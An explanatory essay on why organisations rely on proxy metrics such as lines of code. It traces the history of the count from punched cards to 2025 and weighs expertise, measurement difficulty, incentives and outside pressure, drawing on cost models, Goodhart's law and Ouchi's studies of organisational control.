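# Why organisations measure proxies such as lines of code when they cannot judge the quality of work

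## What a proxy metric is, and four reasons for using one

A proxy metric is a countable quantity that an organisation measures in place of the quality it cares about. Schools use test scores this way, and software companies have used lines of code. Organisations still use proxy metrics despite decades of complaints.

Suppose a manager who cannot read code has to choose which of two programmers to promote. The company's records show that one submitted 100 changes last month and the other submitted 4. LinkedIn's *Metrics and Performance Reviews* uses these same numbers. The counts don't show how much the changes helped or hurt the company. The 4 changes might have needed a great deal of background research and made the company a million dollars, and the 100 might have been sloppy and cost it a million in lost productivity and lost users.

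A proxy metric gives managers the ranking they have to produce. Braganza (2022), in *Proxyeconomics, a theory and model of proxy-based competition and cultural evolution*, traces the use of proxies to this need for a ranking. To choose among options, people have to compare them on a single scale, and the quality of work has no ready-made scale.

### The vocabulary

The *underlying quality* is whatever the organisation would reward if it could judge the work perfectly. For a programmer, that might be software that works and that a colleague can safely change next year. In *Metrics by proxy*, Alpert (2018) describes the ideal measure of an employee as the value that person generated for the company over some period. No employer can measure that, so companies reward what they can see, such as interviews conducted or new colleagues mentored.

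Economists call the party who wants the work done the *principal* and the party who does it the *agent*. When a homeowner hires a roofer, the homeowner is the principal and the roofer is the agent. The roofer knows far more about the state of the roof, and the two may also want different things. One remedy, which Ribbonfarm's *Goodhart's Law and Why Measurement is Hard* (2016) credits to the economist Stephen Ross, is to pay the agent a base sum plus a bonus for success. But the bonus must depend on some measure of success, so the principal has to find something to count.

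*Construct validity* is the degree to which a measure captures what its users say it measures. Arif, Kuutila and Ralph (2026), in *Assessing the Construct Validity of Object-Oriented, Class-Level Code Quality Metrics*, point out that counting a program's lines measures its size, not its complexity. Tempero and Ralph (2026), in *Making Software Metrics Useful*, give the example of somebody who measures the quality of gardens by counting rocks, because gardens with rocks tend to be harder to manage. The count would be valid only if the garden with fewer rocks were the better one in every comparison. It won't be, and some rocks may even improve a garden. Tempero and Ralph think that many proposed software metrics have a lot in common with the rock count.

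Some measures can be ruled out before anyone collects data. *Teaching Software Metrology* (2024) rejects app-store stars as a measure of code quality because most of the people who leave them never see the code. Other failures show up only in statistical tests. Arif and colleagues tested common code metrics and found 24 that hold up as measures of attributes such as size, and ten that match no known dimension of software quality. People who build measures don't always check them. In *Measuring what Matters* (2025), Bean, Kearns and colleagues reviewed 445 articles that introduced benchmarks, the standard tests researchers use to score AI language models. Only 53.4% presented evidence of construct validity, meaning evidence that the benchmark measures what it is supposed to measure.

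### Four causes, and what each predicts

An organisation might settle for counting lines of code for four main reasons, each of which leads to a different expectation about what happens when circumstances change.

The manager in the example lacks *expertise*. The American Interest's *The Costs of Accountability* (2015) describes how this became common. From the 1950s American business schools set out to train general managers whose skills would apply in any industry, and later in the century more and more organisations hired leaders from outside, often from unrelated fields. These leaders used standardised measurements to understand organisations they had not spent a career learning about. If lack of expertise is the reason for using a proxy, the team should stop counting changes once an experienced programmer is in charge.

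A small piece of evidence for this comes from Google. A former leader of its Code Health group told The Pragmatic Engineer, a newsletter, that colleagues would come to the group's meetings to ask which metric to use for code quality, and were always told not to use quantitative metrics for it. But competent managers can judge work directly only if they have time to look at it. *Goodhart as epistemologist* points out that once a system is too large for one manager to keep in mind, somebody has to take measurements and write reports. A brilliant programmer who runs a department of a thousand may know as little about any one person's code as a manager who cannot read code.

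*Measurement difficulty* lies in the work itself. Before accepting a paper, a journal editor wants to know whether other scientists will be able to replicate the finding. Braganza notes that this information is not available in the short term, even to an expert editor. If this is why organisations use proxies, we would expect experts to use them too, even on work they understand. Alpert describes engineers doing this. They care about how quickly a web page loads on users' own devices, but data from those devices are too noisy to show small changes, so a team may decide to reduce file size instead. If twenty people each trim five kilobytes, they remove a hundred in total, which is almost certainly a practical improvement.

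Difficulty explains the use of a proxy only when experts find the quality hard to judge. It is not enough that they find it hard to put a number on, because people can judge many things that are hard to quantify. Muller (2018), who wrote *The Tyranny of Metrics*, gives the example of mentoring, which an organisation can evaluate, but only by judgement. Cyclomatic complexity, a popular score that counts the independent paths through a piece of code, provides another example. Tempero and Ralph say it is easy to find two functions where the one with the higher score seems less complex when somebody compares them directly. The person comparing them has noticed something that the score leaves out.

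Organisations sometimes have people who are competent to judge the work but don't ask them to. Careful judgement takes time, and the person who does it may get nothing in return. This reason for using a proxy is *weak incentives to judge well*. *On the folly of rewarding A, while hoping for B* (Kerr, 1995), an update of a 1975 management article, gives an example. Firms seldom find out whether an expensive new management programme was worth the money. The staff who would normally evaluate it are often the same people who introduced it and persuaded top management to pay for it, and they prefer to collect anecdotes about how well it went. The consultants also collect anecdotes, to use with their next client. If weak incentives are the problem, competent judges should exist and go unused, and hiring more of them should change little until somebody stands to gain from an accurate verdict.

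The last reason is *legal or political constraint*. In *Trust in Numbers*, the historian Theodore Porter describes the engineers who planned waterways for the US government. They had definite ideas about where a canal or a dam belonged, and political negotiation had always been part of the planning. When such projects multiplied from the New Deal onwards, critics and competitors attacked this way of working. The engineers reluctantly adopted cost-benefit figures and pretended that their decisions were purely a matter of calculation. Muller describes other sources of the same pressure. Members of groups that have suffered from prejudice may see prejudice in personal judgement, and the public may suspect that schools and police departments serve their own employees. If this explanation is right, managers will keep a metric they privately disbelieve when outsiders demand a number, and what they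 report will differ from what they say among themselves.

Replacing the manager with someone who can judge the work helps separate the first two explanations. The counting should stop if the old manager was merely ignorant, but continue if the work is hard for anyone to assess. Weak incentives and outside pressure are harder to tell apart, because in both cases people who could judge the work well don't do so. If outside pressure was the cause, the counting should stop once outsiders no longer ask for the number, whereas under weak incentives it should continue. In practice, several causes usually act at once, so clean tests are rare.

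Kerr gave a different list of four reasons: managers' fascination with "objective" criteria, their attention to whatever is most visible, a preference for morality or equity over efficiency, and hypocrisy. Visibility is close to measurement difficulty, and a concern for equity often reaches an organisation as a legal or political demand. Hypocrisy is harder to place, because Kerr means that the rewarder may be getting the behaviour it wanted all along, whatever it announces. Manheim (2023), in *Building less-flawed metrics*, describes a company that in theory promotes people on metrics, while its managers apply the metrics selectively to cover decisions they made on other grounds. Those managers gain nothing from a more accurate measure, so the case probably belongs with weak incentives, but it also means that an outsider cannot assume the professed goal is the real one.

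### Adopting, keeping and gaming

Arguments about metrics often confuse three questions: why an organisation adopts a proxy, why it keeps the proxy after its faults are widely known, and how the proxy affects people's behaviour. The answers can differ within a single case. The engineers Porter describes adopted cost-benefit figures to fend off critics. They then could not abandon the figures, because opponents could hold them to that standard in public hearings and legal actions, and they soon had to formalise their makeshift calculations.

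Braganza uses the term *lock-in* for a system that stays stable although people widely acknowledge its problems. Competition alone can cause lock-in, because someone who pursues the real goal at the expense of the proxy may lose out to rivals who pursue the proxy, and the rivals' habits spread. A manager may therefore keep using a number they privately don't believe in even when no law or politician requires it, so disbelief alone does not show that the manager is politically constrained.

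According to *Goodhart's law*, a measure loses its link to the goal once people come under pressure to raise it. Kerr describes an insurance company that wanted to pay surgical claims accurately and measured this by tracking returned cheques and letters of complaint. New staff soon learned the informal rule "When in doubt, pay it out!", because underpaid customers were likely to protest while overpaid customers often kept quiet.

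The British economist Charles Goodhart made the original observation in 1975, about monetary policy, though Manheim thinks that the social scientist Donald Campbell made it first. Hoskin (1996), in *The ‘awful idea of accountability’*, phrased it as "every measure which becomes a target becomes a bad measure". The popular wording, that a measure ceases to be a good one when it becomes a target, comes from *‘Improving ratings’*, a 1997 paper by the anthropologist Marilyn Strathern on audit in British universities.

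Taken literally, those wordings are too strong, because they rule out every target. *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law* (2025) writes the goal G as the proxy M plus a discrepancy ξ, so that G = M + ξ. It represents pressure on the proxy by considering only cases where M exceeds a threshold m, and raising m. In the strong form of the law, the average value of the goal among those cases, E[G | M > m], then falls towards the lowest value the goal can take. The average can also rise towards the highest value, with proxy and goal still correlated, in which case there is no Goodhart effect. The outcome depends on how ξ behaves when M is large.

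The link between a proxy and what it stands for can weaken even when nobody cheats. Manheim observes that taller people tend to be better at basketball, but that among the tallest people, the best few players are unlikely to be the very tallest.

None of this explains why the insurer chose to count complaints. Whether staff later game a metric does not show whether the organisation had a good reason to adopt it.

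### When counting is the sensible choice

Judging work takes skilled people's time, and their judgement goes wrong in known ways. The American Interest's essay opposes the spread of metrics but accepts that decisions based on standardised measurement are often better than those based on personal experience. For example, a doctor who meets a rare disorder should rely on criteria drawn from many cases, because no single practitioner will have seen enough of them. Alpert defends counting things such as interviews as an attempt to be fair and relatively repeatable, which matters to an employee who suspects that the boss has favourites. A principal who does not trust the agent may also prefer a crude number that anyone can check to a better one that only the agent can supply. Ribbonfarm calls that strategy common and mediocre, but it may be the best one available to a principal who cannot verify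 anything else.

Whether a proxy is useful also depends on its purpose. LinkedIn warns managers against judging individual engineers by their output counts, but finds such counts useful for large groups. Across a thousand developers, the difference between one important job that took 100 hours and 100 unimportant jobs that took an hour each evens out, and a long fall in the volume of code reviews is worth investigating. *Getting What You Measure*, an article that draws on a software consultancy's work, similarly treats a sudden drop in a program's lines of code as a reason to ask what happened.

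So using a proxy does not by itself show that anyone has made a mistake. That would take evidence that the organisation kept counting even though a better judgement was available and worth the money and effort.

The nine cases below range from programming in the 1960s to the grading of AI systems in 2026. One or two of the four causes stand out in each case, which makes the causes easier to tell apart. The set is a poor guide to how common each cause is, because an ordinary office where all four are mixed together would not have qualified. It probably also overrepresents proxies that caused problems, since people have little reason to write about one that works well.

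## Lines of code as a measure of programmers

In the 1960s programmers typed their programs on punched cards, usually one statement to a card. Sommerville (2008), in *Software productivity*, traces the counting of lines to this practice, because anyone could find a program's length by counting its cards, even without knowing how to program.

By the late 1960s companies routinely used lines of code in two ratios, according to *History of software metrics as a subject area*, a web page from 1999. They divided the lines in a finished program by the months of work it took, and treated the result as a measure of the programmers' productivity. They also divided the number of defects by thousands of lines of code (KLOC), and treated that as a measure of quality.

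Managers at the time saw no respectable alternative to counting lines of code. In his master's thesis, *A Study of Quantitative Measurements of Programmer Productivity*, the US Navy lieutenant Spooner (1982) recalls that people regarded programming as an art for many years. On that view, a manager could judge a programmer's progress only by personal opinion, as with a painter's, which Spooner considered unacceptable in an industry that has to make a profit. Engineers were also expected to measure things, and the term "software engineering" had been in use since the late 1960s.

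### What counts as a line

A *physical line* is one line of text in a program's file. A *logical line* is one complete instruction, however many physical lines it takes up. On punched cards, the two usually matched. In a later language such as Java, a programmer can put two short instructions on one physical line or spread a long one across five.

Anyone counting lines must also decide how to treat comments (notes that the computer ignores), blank lines, code copied from older programs, and test code that the customer never receives. Spooner cites studies in which counts for the same program differed by more than a factor of two. He proposed giving a comment a fifth of the credit of an ordinary line, and only if it filled all eighty characters of the card.

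The problem remained after punched cards fell out of use. Arif and colleagues ran three analysis tools over the same Java classes, and the results suggested that the tools count lines differently. In the first project they studied, all three counts tracked class size closely, with statistical loadings of 0.98 or 0.99, where 1 is close to a perfect match. Across 22 other projects, two of the tools had loadings of 0.95 and 0.99, but the third tool's loading fell to 0.39. Lines of code can therefore be a good measure of a program's size if the right tool counts them, but using size to stand for something else is a bigger problem.

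### Estimating cost from size

One thing that size does predict fairly well is cost. According to Basili, in *Models and Metrics for Software Management and Engineering*, the most common way to estimate the work in a project was to treat it as a function of size alone:

effort = a × size^b

An organisation finds the constants a and b by fitting the equation to its own past projects. Walston and Felix, two researchers at IBM's Federal Systems Division, did this with 60 projects of 4,000 to 467,000 lines. The projects had taken from 12 to 11,758 person-months, where a person-month is the work one person does in a month. The resulting equation was effort = 5.2 × KLOC^0.91.

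The best-known formula of this kind is COCOMO, the Constructive Cost Model, which Barry Boehm of the defence contractor TRW published in 1981. Scacchi (1995), in *Understanding Software Productivity*, traces it to a program that TRW used to estimate costs when it competed for large government software projects. In its basic form, for a small team doing familiar work, the formula is:

effort = 2.4 × KLOC^1.05 person-months

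For a program of 32,000 lines, the estimate is 2.4 × 32^1.05, or about 91 person-months. Because the exponent is slightly above 1, doubling the size of a program slightly more than doubles the work. IBM's equation gives 122 person-months for the same program, a third more. Basili warns that the constants come from one organisation's projects and may not transfer to another.

The estimator also has to guess the number of lines before anybody has written them. In the article *Software Engineering Economics*, which shares its title with the 1981 book, Boehm says that cost estimates can be wrong by a factor of four in either direction when people first discuss a new application. The 91 person-months might turn out to be 23 or 365. Once the team has written the requirements, the factor falls to about 1.5. Boehm advised managers to combine formulas with other methods, such as expert judgement,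 and to look again wherever the answers disagreed.

The formula behind this estimate does not support rating programmers by their monthly output, though it is easy to use it that way. If 32,000 lines should take 91 person-months, a programmer should produce about 350 lines a month, and somebody who produces 200 looks slow. But the formula implies about 370 lines a month on a 10,000-line program and about 330 on a 100,000-line one, so people on bigger projects would get lower scores through no fault of their own. Boehm's fuller models also include staff ability as a separate input from size, which would be unnecessary if lines of code already measured ability. Scacchi reports that Boehm found the capability of the team and the complexity of the product to have the greatest effect on cost.

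### The language paradox

Lines of code per month fails most clearly as a measure of productivity when two teams use different languages. *Cross-language productivity comparisons* (Sommerville, 2008) gives the example of a system that a team could write in either assembly language, which specifies the processor's individual operations, or C, where one line can specify several.

| | Assembly language | C |
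|---|---|---|
| Lines of code | 5,000 | 1,500 |
| Development time | 28 weeks | 20 weeks |
| Lines per month | 714 | 300 |

The C team delivers the same system eight weeks sooner and for less money, and its score is less than half as high.

Sommerville explains that the development time covers every activity, while the line count reflects only the programming. Three of the five phases in the example take ten weeks in total whichever language the team chooses, and the C team has fewer lines to spread those weeks over. The measure also favours assembly language because a line of it is a smaller piece of work than a line of C. Spooner reprints an earlier example by Capers Jones, in which a program takes 2,000 lines and 16 weeks in assembly language but 500 lines and 12 weeks in a higher-level language. When Spooner recalculates the figures using only the weeks spent on coding, the assembly programmer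 still writes more lines a month, 2,000 against 1,000.

Jones's example comes from an IBM technical report of January 1977, so IBM had a clear account of the measure's fault in its own files. A decade later, according to Steve Ballmer of Microsoft, IBM still wanted to base payments on how many thousand lines of code were written.

### One program, five objectives

A line count can mislead even when everyone writes the same program. In *Goals and Performance in Computer Programming* (1974), Gerald Weinberg and Edward Schulman gave five teams the same programming problem, told each to optimise for a different objective, and then ranked every program on all five objectives.

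| Team's objective | Effort | Number of statements | Memory used | Clarity of program | Clarity of output |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Least effort | 1 | 4 | 4 | 5 | 3 |
| Fewest statements | 2–3 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 5 |
| Least memory | 5 | 2 | 1 | 4 | 4 |
| Clearest program | 4 | 3 | 3 | 2 | 2 |
| Clearest output | 2–3 | 5 | 5 | 1 | 1 |

Four teams came first on their own objective, and the team that aimed for a clear program came second on clarity. No team did well on everything. The team that wrote the most statements produced the clearest program and the clearest output, while the team that wrote the fewest had the least clear output. In this case, a manager who rewarded long programs would have picked the clearest one, but a manager who cared about memory would have wanted nearly the reverse.

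Weinberg and Schulman's experiment had only five teams, and the exact ranks might well change if somebody repeated it. But it shows that good programmers will give a manager what he or she asks for, usually at the expense of something else. Weinberg and Schulman were also able to rank the five programs by clarity, even though clarity, like good mentoring, has no natural unit.

### What managers wanted in 1982, and what companies counted

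Spooner wrote the thesis for the Fleet Material Support Office, a Navy organisation that maintained software for the supply system. The number of programs it maintained had grown from 5,389 in 1977 to 9,454 in April 1982. The office had also been through a hiring freeze, and programmers' salaries were rising by 15% a year. It needed its existing staff to produce more, and it needed a way to compare their output from year to year to see whether they were doing so.

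Spooner lists four uses for productivity measures, taken from an industry workshop: motivating people, understanding what affects their work, evaluating performance, and managing schedules and budgets. Managers often also wanted to find exceptional performers and people who needed training. A good supervisor can spot a weak programmer without numbers. A supervisor's opinion is much harder to use for comparing this year with 1977, or the Navy with an industry average, because supervisors don't share a consistent unit of measurement. Lines of code seemed to offer such a unit, but companies defined a line so differently that comparisons between them meant little.

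To find out what companies actually did, Spooner interviewed people at four of them.

| Company | What it counted | How it used the figures |
|---|---|---|
| IBM (Santa Teresa laboratory) | Lines per person-year, and a "difficulty" score based on the symbols in a program | Lines to check the effect of new tools and compare itself with the industry; difficulty to decide which programs needed rewriting |
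| Amdahl | Work finished against an agreed schedule, trouble reports, and, for applications, COBOL statements | Managers' reviews, in which statement counts mattered very little |
| SDC | Lines sorted by type and weighted for complexity, and pages of documentation | Estimating costs |
| TRW | Documented lines of 80 characters per person-month, weighted for complexity and reliability | Measuring productivity |

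Amdahl is the best evidence here that organisations rely on line counts because they lack the expertise to judge the work. The company made computers that could run IBM's software, and it employed experienced, senior programmers in groups of two or three. In the systems section, a manager and a team leader agreed on each task and its deadline, and later discussed the results with the programmers. Spooner concluded from the interviews that Amdahl's method depended mainly on the experience of its managers and programmers. People at Amdahl could judge the work and gave the line count little weight, as the expertise explanation predicts.

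But Amdahl differed from the others in more than expertise. Its systems section had only 50 to 75 programmers, so managers could keep track of them. The section added small pieces of code to IBM's software and had to avoid disturbing it, so every extra line was a nuisance. The other companies also had experts. Three software measurement specialists at the IBM laboratory wrote in the *IBM Systems Journal* in 1981 that lines of code were imprecise but could at least be counted, and that IBM would keep using them until somebody found something better. TRW, Boehm's own employer, agreed that the difficulty score deserved more study but had no resources to spare for it.

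These experts knew the count was flawed but kept it because each alternative was either unproven or expensive to test. The main problem was the difficulty of measurement, though weak incentives also contributed at TRW. Spooner noticed a stronger incentive problem in the Navy office, where some employees' grades and salaries depended on how many people they managed. If a measure had revealed a large gain in productivity, they might have lost staff and therefore their grade.

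Spooner was puzzled that the industry put up with any of this. He pointed out that a construction engineer would describe a building by its floors or rooms, not by its bricks and girders. He asked why researchers insisted on counting lines, but left the question to the reader.

### IBM, Microsoft and payment by the thousand lines

In the late 1980s, IBM and Microsoft were developing an operating system called OS/2. IBM designed it and asked Microsoft to write the code. Steve Ballmer, then a senior Microsoft executive and later its chief executive, described the arrangement in a documentary about the personal computer industry (PBS, *The Television Program Transcripts*). He said IBM had a "religion" of counting K-LOCs, or thousands of lines of code, and wanted to use the count to decide how much money each company made from OS/2. According to Ballmer, Microsoft's managers kept asking whether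 the company should earn less if a developer had a good idea and made the program smaller and faster by writing 4,000 lines instead of 20,000.

Ballmer was hardly a neutral witness, because he was giving Microsoft's side of a negotiation with IBM, and the companies had since become rivals. He says what IBM wanted, but not whether the contract ever paid by the line. Jim Cannavino took over the work at IBM in 1989. He told the same programme that OS/2 was not going to succeed the way the companies were managing it and that the contracts had given Microsoft most of the control, but he did not mention lines of code.

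If Ballmer's account is right, it is hard to attribute IBM's demand to ignorance, since the company employed thousands of programmers who could read Microsoft's code. But IBM lacked a judgement of the code that both sides would accept. If its engineers had rated the code, IBM would have had a reason to give a low rating, and Microsoft would have had every reason to dispute it. Either company could check a line count. Mistrust gives two firms a stronger reason to use a crude number than it gives a manager and an employee.

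### Lines spent, and a substitute for lines

The Dutch computer scientist Edsger Dijkstra made a more general version of Ballmer's complaint in *On the Cruelty of Really Teaching Computing Science* (1988). He argued that people who count lines of code should treat them as an expense, as "lines spent" rather than "lines produced", and that the usual practice did the opposite.

The cost models treat lines of code as a cost, as Dijkstra did. In COCOMO, more lines mean more effort, and they count as an achievement only when a manager divides lines by effort. Lines also cost money after delivery. Spooner puts up to 70% of a project's costs in the maintenance stage, and reports that Boehm recommended estimating maintenance by multiplying the original development effort by the share of the program's instructions that change in a typical year. If 15% of the 32,000-line program changes each year,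 maintaining it takes about 14 person-months a year. A programmer who did the same job in half the lines would save the company some of that effort every year but would have a worse productivity score.

The most serious attempt to repair the measure was *function points*, which Allan Albrecht, a manager at IBM, proposed in 1979. They count what a program does for its users, whatever language it is written in. In the version that Spooner reproduces, each kind of input counts for 4 points, each output for 5, each type of inquiry for 4 and each master file for 10. A system with 20 inputs, 15 outputs, 10 inquiries and 5 files therefore scores 80 + 75 + 40 + 50 = 245. The person counting then rates ten features that make the work harder, such as heavy use of the machine, from 0 to 5, and uses the total to adjust the score by up to 25% either way.

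Counting function points removes the language paradox. Sommerville's two versions do the same things for their users, so they should receive the same number of points. The C team finishes in 20 weeks instead of 28, which makes it 40% more productive by this measure.

Albrecht's method requires somebody to decide whether a given screen is an input or an inquiry, and the choice can change the score. Users help to set the weights, and Spooner observes that they often don't know what they want, so the method needs talented interviewers. Scacchi also questions Albrecht's evidence. Albrecht reported that productivity had tripled over 24 projects, but he did not explain where the weights came from, and he had told the supervisors who worked for him to collect the data. That may have encouraged them to build programs in ways that earned more points. It was also unclear whether the method would work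 outside business software, with its large files and printed reports.

A manager could count a program's lines from its deck of punched cards without understanding the program. To count function points properly, a company needs trained people who understand what the program is for. A company with such people could also ask them to judge the program's quality. Some estimators converted function points into lines because their cost models required a size in lines.

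### Why the count lasted

*Successes and failures*, a companion to the 1999 web history, lists lines of code among the few software metrics that had succeeded, in the sense that people routinely use them. It says lines are easy to compute and picture, because people in the industry know roughly what a 100-line program looks like. It also calls lines of code a very poor measure of size and function points very hard to apply properly.

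Counting lines is convenient, but there is also evidence in its favour. Scacchi describes a study of 278 business applications in Australia which found that lines, statements, procedure calls and several other measures of a program were all highly correlated. If so, organisations have little reason to pay for the more expensive measures. Researchers at IBM and TRW similarly concluded that the size measures the computer scientist Maurice Halstead had derived from counting a program's symbols did no better than lines. Companies also had no obvious reason to switch to newer estimating methods. Menzies, Yang and colleagues (2016) reported in *Negative Results for Software Effort Estimation* that no study had yet compared the latest methods with decades-old ones such as COCOMO.

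Spooner thought lines were the only measure available for maintenance work, because that work consists of changing individual lines. In the same pages, Spooner called lines a poor measure of what programmers produce. The two positions are compatible, because a company that wants to know how much code it will have to maintain next year should count the code, but the count is much weaker evidence of who wrote the code well.

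Outside pressure also played a part, at least in the United States. *Successes and failures* describes metrics programmes as a "grudge purchase" that companies made when things were going badly or to satisfy an outside assessor. The biggest trigger was the Capability Maturity Model, a scheme for rating how well organisations manage software development. To reach its higher levels, a company had to show that it used metrics. Collecting them typically added 4–8% to the cost of a project, and there were almost no convincing accounts of long-term benefits. The scheme called for metrics in general, so it doesn't explain why a company chose lines of code in particular. But a company that has to satisfy an assessor, and doubts that metrics will help, has good reason to pick the cheapest ones.

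### Use in 2025

Few programmers now report using lines of code as a measure. Giray, Demirörs and colleagues (2025), in *An Empirical Study of Generative AI Adoption in Software Engineering*, surveyed 204 practitioners in 38 countries between May and November 2025. Of these, 115 answered a question about whether they measured size, productivity or quality with an objective metric. About 58% said they used none, 2.7% (about three people) mentioned lines of code, and 3.5% mentioned function points.

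The most common answer among those who did measure was story points, at 19%. A story point is a team's own estimate of how much work a task will involve, so the leading "objective" metric is based on the judgement of the people who do the work. Another 12% named velocity, the number of story points a team completes in a given period.

The survey can't show that employers have stopped counting, because the researchers recruited many of the respondents through their own contacts and a manager can count a programmer's lines without mentioning it. Some employers now count other things instead, such as pull requests and AI tokens. Researchers still regularly use lines of code. Arif and colleagues note that recent studies of AI-written programs rely on them, along with other traditional metrics, to assess code quality.

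Still, if more than half of these practitioners work without an objective metric, the difficulty of measuring software cannot by itself force an organisation to use a proxy. Software has not become easier to measure since 1982. Difficulty best explains why companies that wanted a number chose lines of code, since every other measure was harder to collect or no more accurate. They usually wanted a number because they had to price a bid, defend a budget, pay a partner or satisfy an assessor. Some of these demands were legal or political constraints from outside, and others were ordinary business needs that a supervisor's opinion could not meet.

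There is less evidence that organisations counted lines because they lacked expertise. Amdahl's experienced managers did largely ignore the count, but IBM and TRW kept it even though they had some of the best-informed people in the field. Weak incentives probably helped the measure survive, since nobody at TRW had the resources to study a better one and some Navy supervisors stood to lose from accurate results. There is little sign that weak incentives led anyone to start counting lines.

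## Department stores and software projects: how managers supervise work they do not understand

In the late 1970s, William Ouchi, a management researcher at the University of California, Los Angeles, worked for two years with the parts distribution division of a large company. Its purchasing department had 22 employees, who bought about 100,000 different items a year from some 3,000 manufacturers. The warehouse had about 1,400 employees, who stored the items and packed them for customers.

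*A Conceptual Framework for the Design of Organizational Control Mechanisms* (Ouchi, 1979) describes 22 people who bought goods from 3,000 manufacturers and could not have understood how each one did its work. A buyer described the item to three or four manufacturers, asked each for a price, and considered what was known about their honesty and past performance. Competition kept the prices reasonable, so nobody had to inspect the factories. In the warehouse, packing a box had no market price, so foremen watched people work, asked them why they were doing a job in a particular way, and checked a record of each person's output at the end of the day.

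The buyers knew as little about making the parts as some managers know about code, but they had a number they could trust. If organisations use proxies because they lack expertise, managers who don't understand the work should measure results more than managers who do. Surveys of shops and software projects give little support to this prediction in this simple form.

### Ouchi's table

Ouchi argued that a manager can monitor only what employees do and what results from it. *Behaviour control* means supervising people by watching how they work, and it requires the manager to know which actions lead to a good result. *Output control* means supervising them by their results, which must be measurable.

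| | People know which steps lead to a good result | People don't know which steps lead to a good result |
|---|---|---|
| Results are easy to measure | Behaviour or output control (Apollo programme) | Output control (fashion boutique) |
| Results are hard to measure | Behaviour control (tin-can plant) | Clan control (research laboratory) |

In a tin-can plant, everyone knows how to make a can. If the workers and machines all follow the right steps, the manager can be sure the cans are good without looking at any of them.

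Nobody can write rules for choosing a high-fashion boutique's dresses, so the owner learns little from watching a buyer work. But the shop's accounts show how much each buyer's dresses sold for, how quickly the stock turned over, and how far the shop marked down the leftovers. The owner wants a profitable shop, and these figures come close to measuring that.

Managers of the Apollo programme could have supervised the work by monitoring each step or by measuring the result. Engineers could specify every step of a trip to the moon, and the result was unambiguous because the capsule either came back or didn't. Ouchi says that an organisation with both options will choose the cheaper one. Measuring the result would have revealed a failure only after it happened, and a single failure would have been so costly that hundreds of ground controllers monitored every step.

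At a large company's research laboratory, neither method works. No rules lead reliably to a discovery, and people may need ten to fifty years to appreciate one. Ouchi expects such a laboratory to rely on *clan control*, which means choosing people carefully, making sure they share the organisation's values, and then largely trusting them. The laboratory hires a few scientists whose long education has taught them what good science is. It also keeps up rituals that remind them of it, such as rough questioning of newcomers in seminars, meetings of professional societies, and articles in learned journals. Ouchi defends these rituals, which many people regard as quaint or even harmful, because they reward the attitudes most likely to lead to success when nobody can yet tell who is succeeding.

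The laboratory is also where a proxy is most likely to mislead. Ouchi warned that when reliable measurement is impossible, a control system that depends on it will probably reward "a narrow range of maladaptive behavior". If the laboratory starts paying scientists by the number of articles they publish, it has turned a ritual into output control, but it still cannot measure discoveries.

Clan control depends on shared values, which people learn more slowly than skills. It therefore needs a stable membership with much in common, which a company that hires strangers every month doesn't have. Ouchi's example is the *hui* and the *tanomoshi*, lending societies among Chinese and Japanese Americans. Only people born into the community could join, and the members knew so much about one another that they could finance new businesses any bank would have found too risky.

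Newcomers also find clan control hard to see. Ouchi describes eager young managers who conclude that the organisation has no controls and begin a campaign to install some. These managers may understand the work well enough, but they don't notice that their colleagues are already judging it.

The table does not specify who has to know which steps lead to a good result, which limits its use for testing the expertise explanation. Nobody can write rules for choosing dresses, but many people can read code, even if a particular manager can't. Both cases belong in the right-hand column, although the boutique's problem is measurement difficulty and the software manager's is missing expertise. To separate them, a researcher has to find out what the individual manager knows.

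### Three studies of organisations and shops

Four years before the table appeared, Ouchi and Maguire (1975), in *Organizational Control*, studied employees at five levels of a hierarchy. They found that managers supervised by watching when they knew how the work led to results, because they could then give instructions. Managers used output measures because they needed legitimate evidence of performance. The two methods were independent, and managers did not substitute one for the other.

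This is hard to reconcile with the expertise explanation. If managers counted because they did not understand the work well enough to judge it by watching, those who watched less should have counted more. The need for "legitimate evidence" suggests that managers often needed the numbers to show somebody else. A department head may know who is good at selling and still need sales figures to justify a pay rise to a superior who has never met the salesperson. In that case, the figures make up for the superior's ignorance rather than the department head's.

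The characteristics of people's tasks and other facts about them together explained about 25% of the variance in how managers supervised them.

In *The relationship between organizational structure and organizational control*, Ouchi (1977) compared 78 department store companies and found that the larger ones made more use of output measures. The number of management levels, the number of separate departments, and the similarity of jobs within a department accounted for this link. Together, structure and the type of customer a company served explained about 33% of the variance in control.

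Even expert senior managers can't watch everyone in a large company. A single figure can rank a whole department only if its members do much the same job.

The most detailed of the shop studies is Eisenhardt's *Control* (1985), which combined Ouchi's table with economists' work on principals and agents. Eisenhardt approached all 95 specialty shops in a shopping centre near San Francisco and got usable answers from 54. They sold things such as clothes, cameras, toys and cheese, and had eight employees on average. Eisenhardt looked at whether each shop paid its salespeople a salary or hourly wage, classed as behaviour control, or at least partly by commission, classed as outcome control (another name for output control).

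Eisenhardt predicted the choice from four things:

- how routine the selling was, judged by the amount of service, the effort customers put into choosing, the time spent with each buyer, and the training a new salesperson needed;
- how easily managers could watch the staff, judged by floor space, number of employees, and salespeople per supervisor;
- how costly it was to administer commissions, judged by the size of the chain and whether a family or private owner held it;
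- how risky that type of retailing was, judged by the number of competitors and the rate of business failures.

Together these explained 49% of the variance and correctly sorted 45 of the 54 shops (83%). Guessing "salary" every time would have been right for 33 (61%). How routine the selling was proved by far the strongest predictor. Shops paid commission where selling took a lot of service and varied from customer to customer, and paid salaries where it was simple.

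The managers who paid commission probably knew no less about selling than the others. Eisenhardt's interviews showed that store managers generally judged salespeople by watching them in person. The shops differed in whether anyone could specify in advance what a good salesperson should do, so the result supports measurement difficulty more than lack of expertise as the reason for paying commission. Commission was also a crude measure of an individual's work, since salespeople usually had no say over stock, prices or advertising.

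Unlike Ouchi and Maguire, Eisenhardt found that close supervision and measuring output could substitute for each other. Small chains that could not afford to administer commissions supervised their staff more closely. The findings may differ partly because Eisenhardt studied how shops paid people, and a shop has to choose some method of pay. A manager in a five-level hierarchy, by contrast, can watch people closely and also report figures to superiors.

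### What the sponsor of a software project knows

Kirsch (1996), in *The Management of Complex Tasks in Organizations*, measured whether the person in charge understood the work, which none of these studies did. Kirsch surveyed 96 participants in 32 projects to develop information systems, and argued that the existing theory was incomplete for work this complex because it left out the controller's knowledge. The controller was the project's sponsor, the manager for whom the developers were building the system. Kirsch also added a fourth type of control, *self-control*, in which people set their own goals and check their own progress.

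| Type of control | What predicted how much of it there was |
|---|---|
| Behaviour control | The extent of monitoring of behaviour, in interaction with the sponsor's knowledge of systems development |
| Outcome control | The extent of monitoring of behaviour, and whether outcomes were measurable |
| Self-control | Whether outcomes were measurable, and the sponsor's knowledge |
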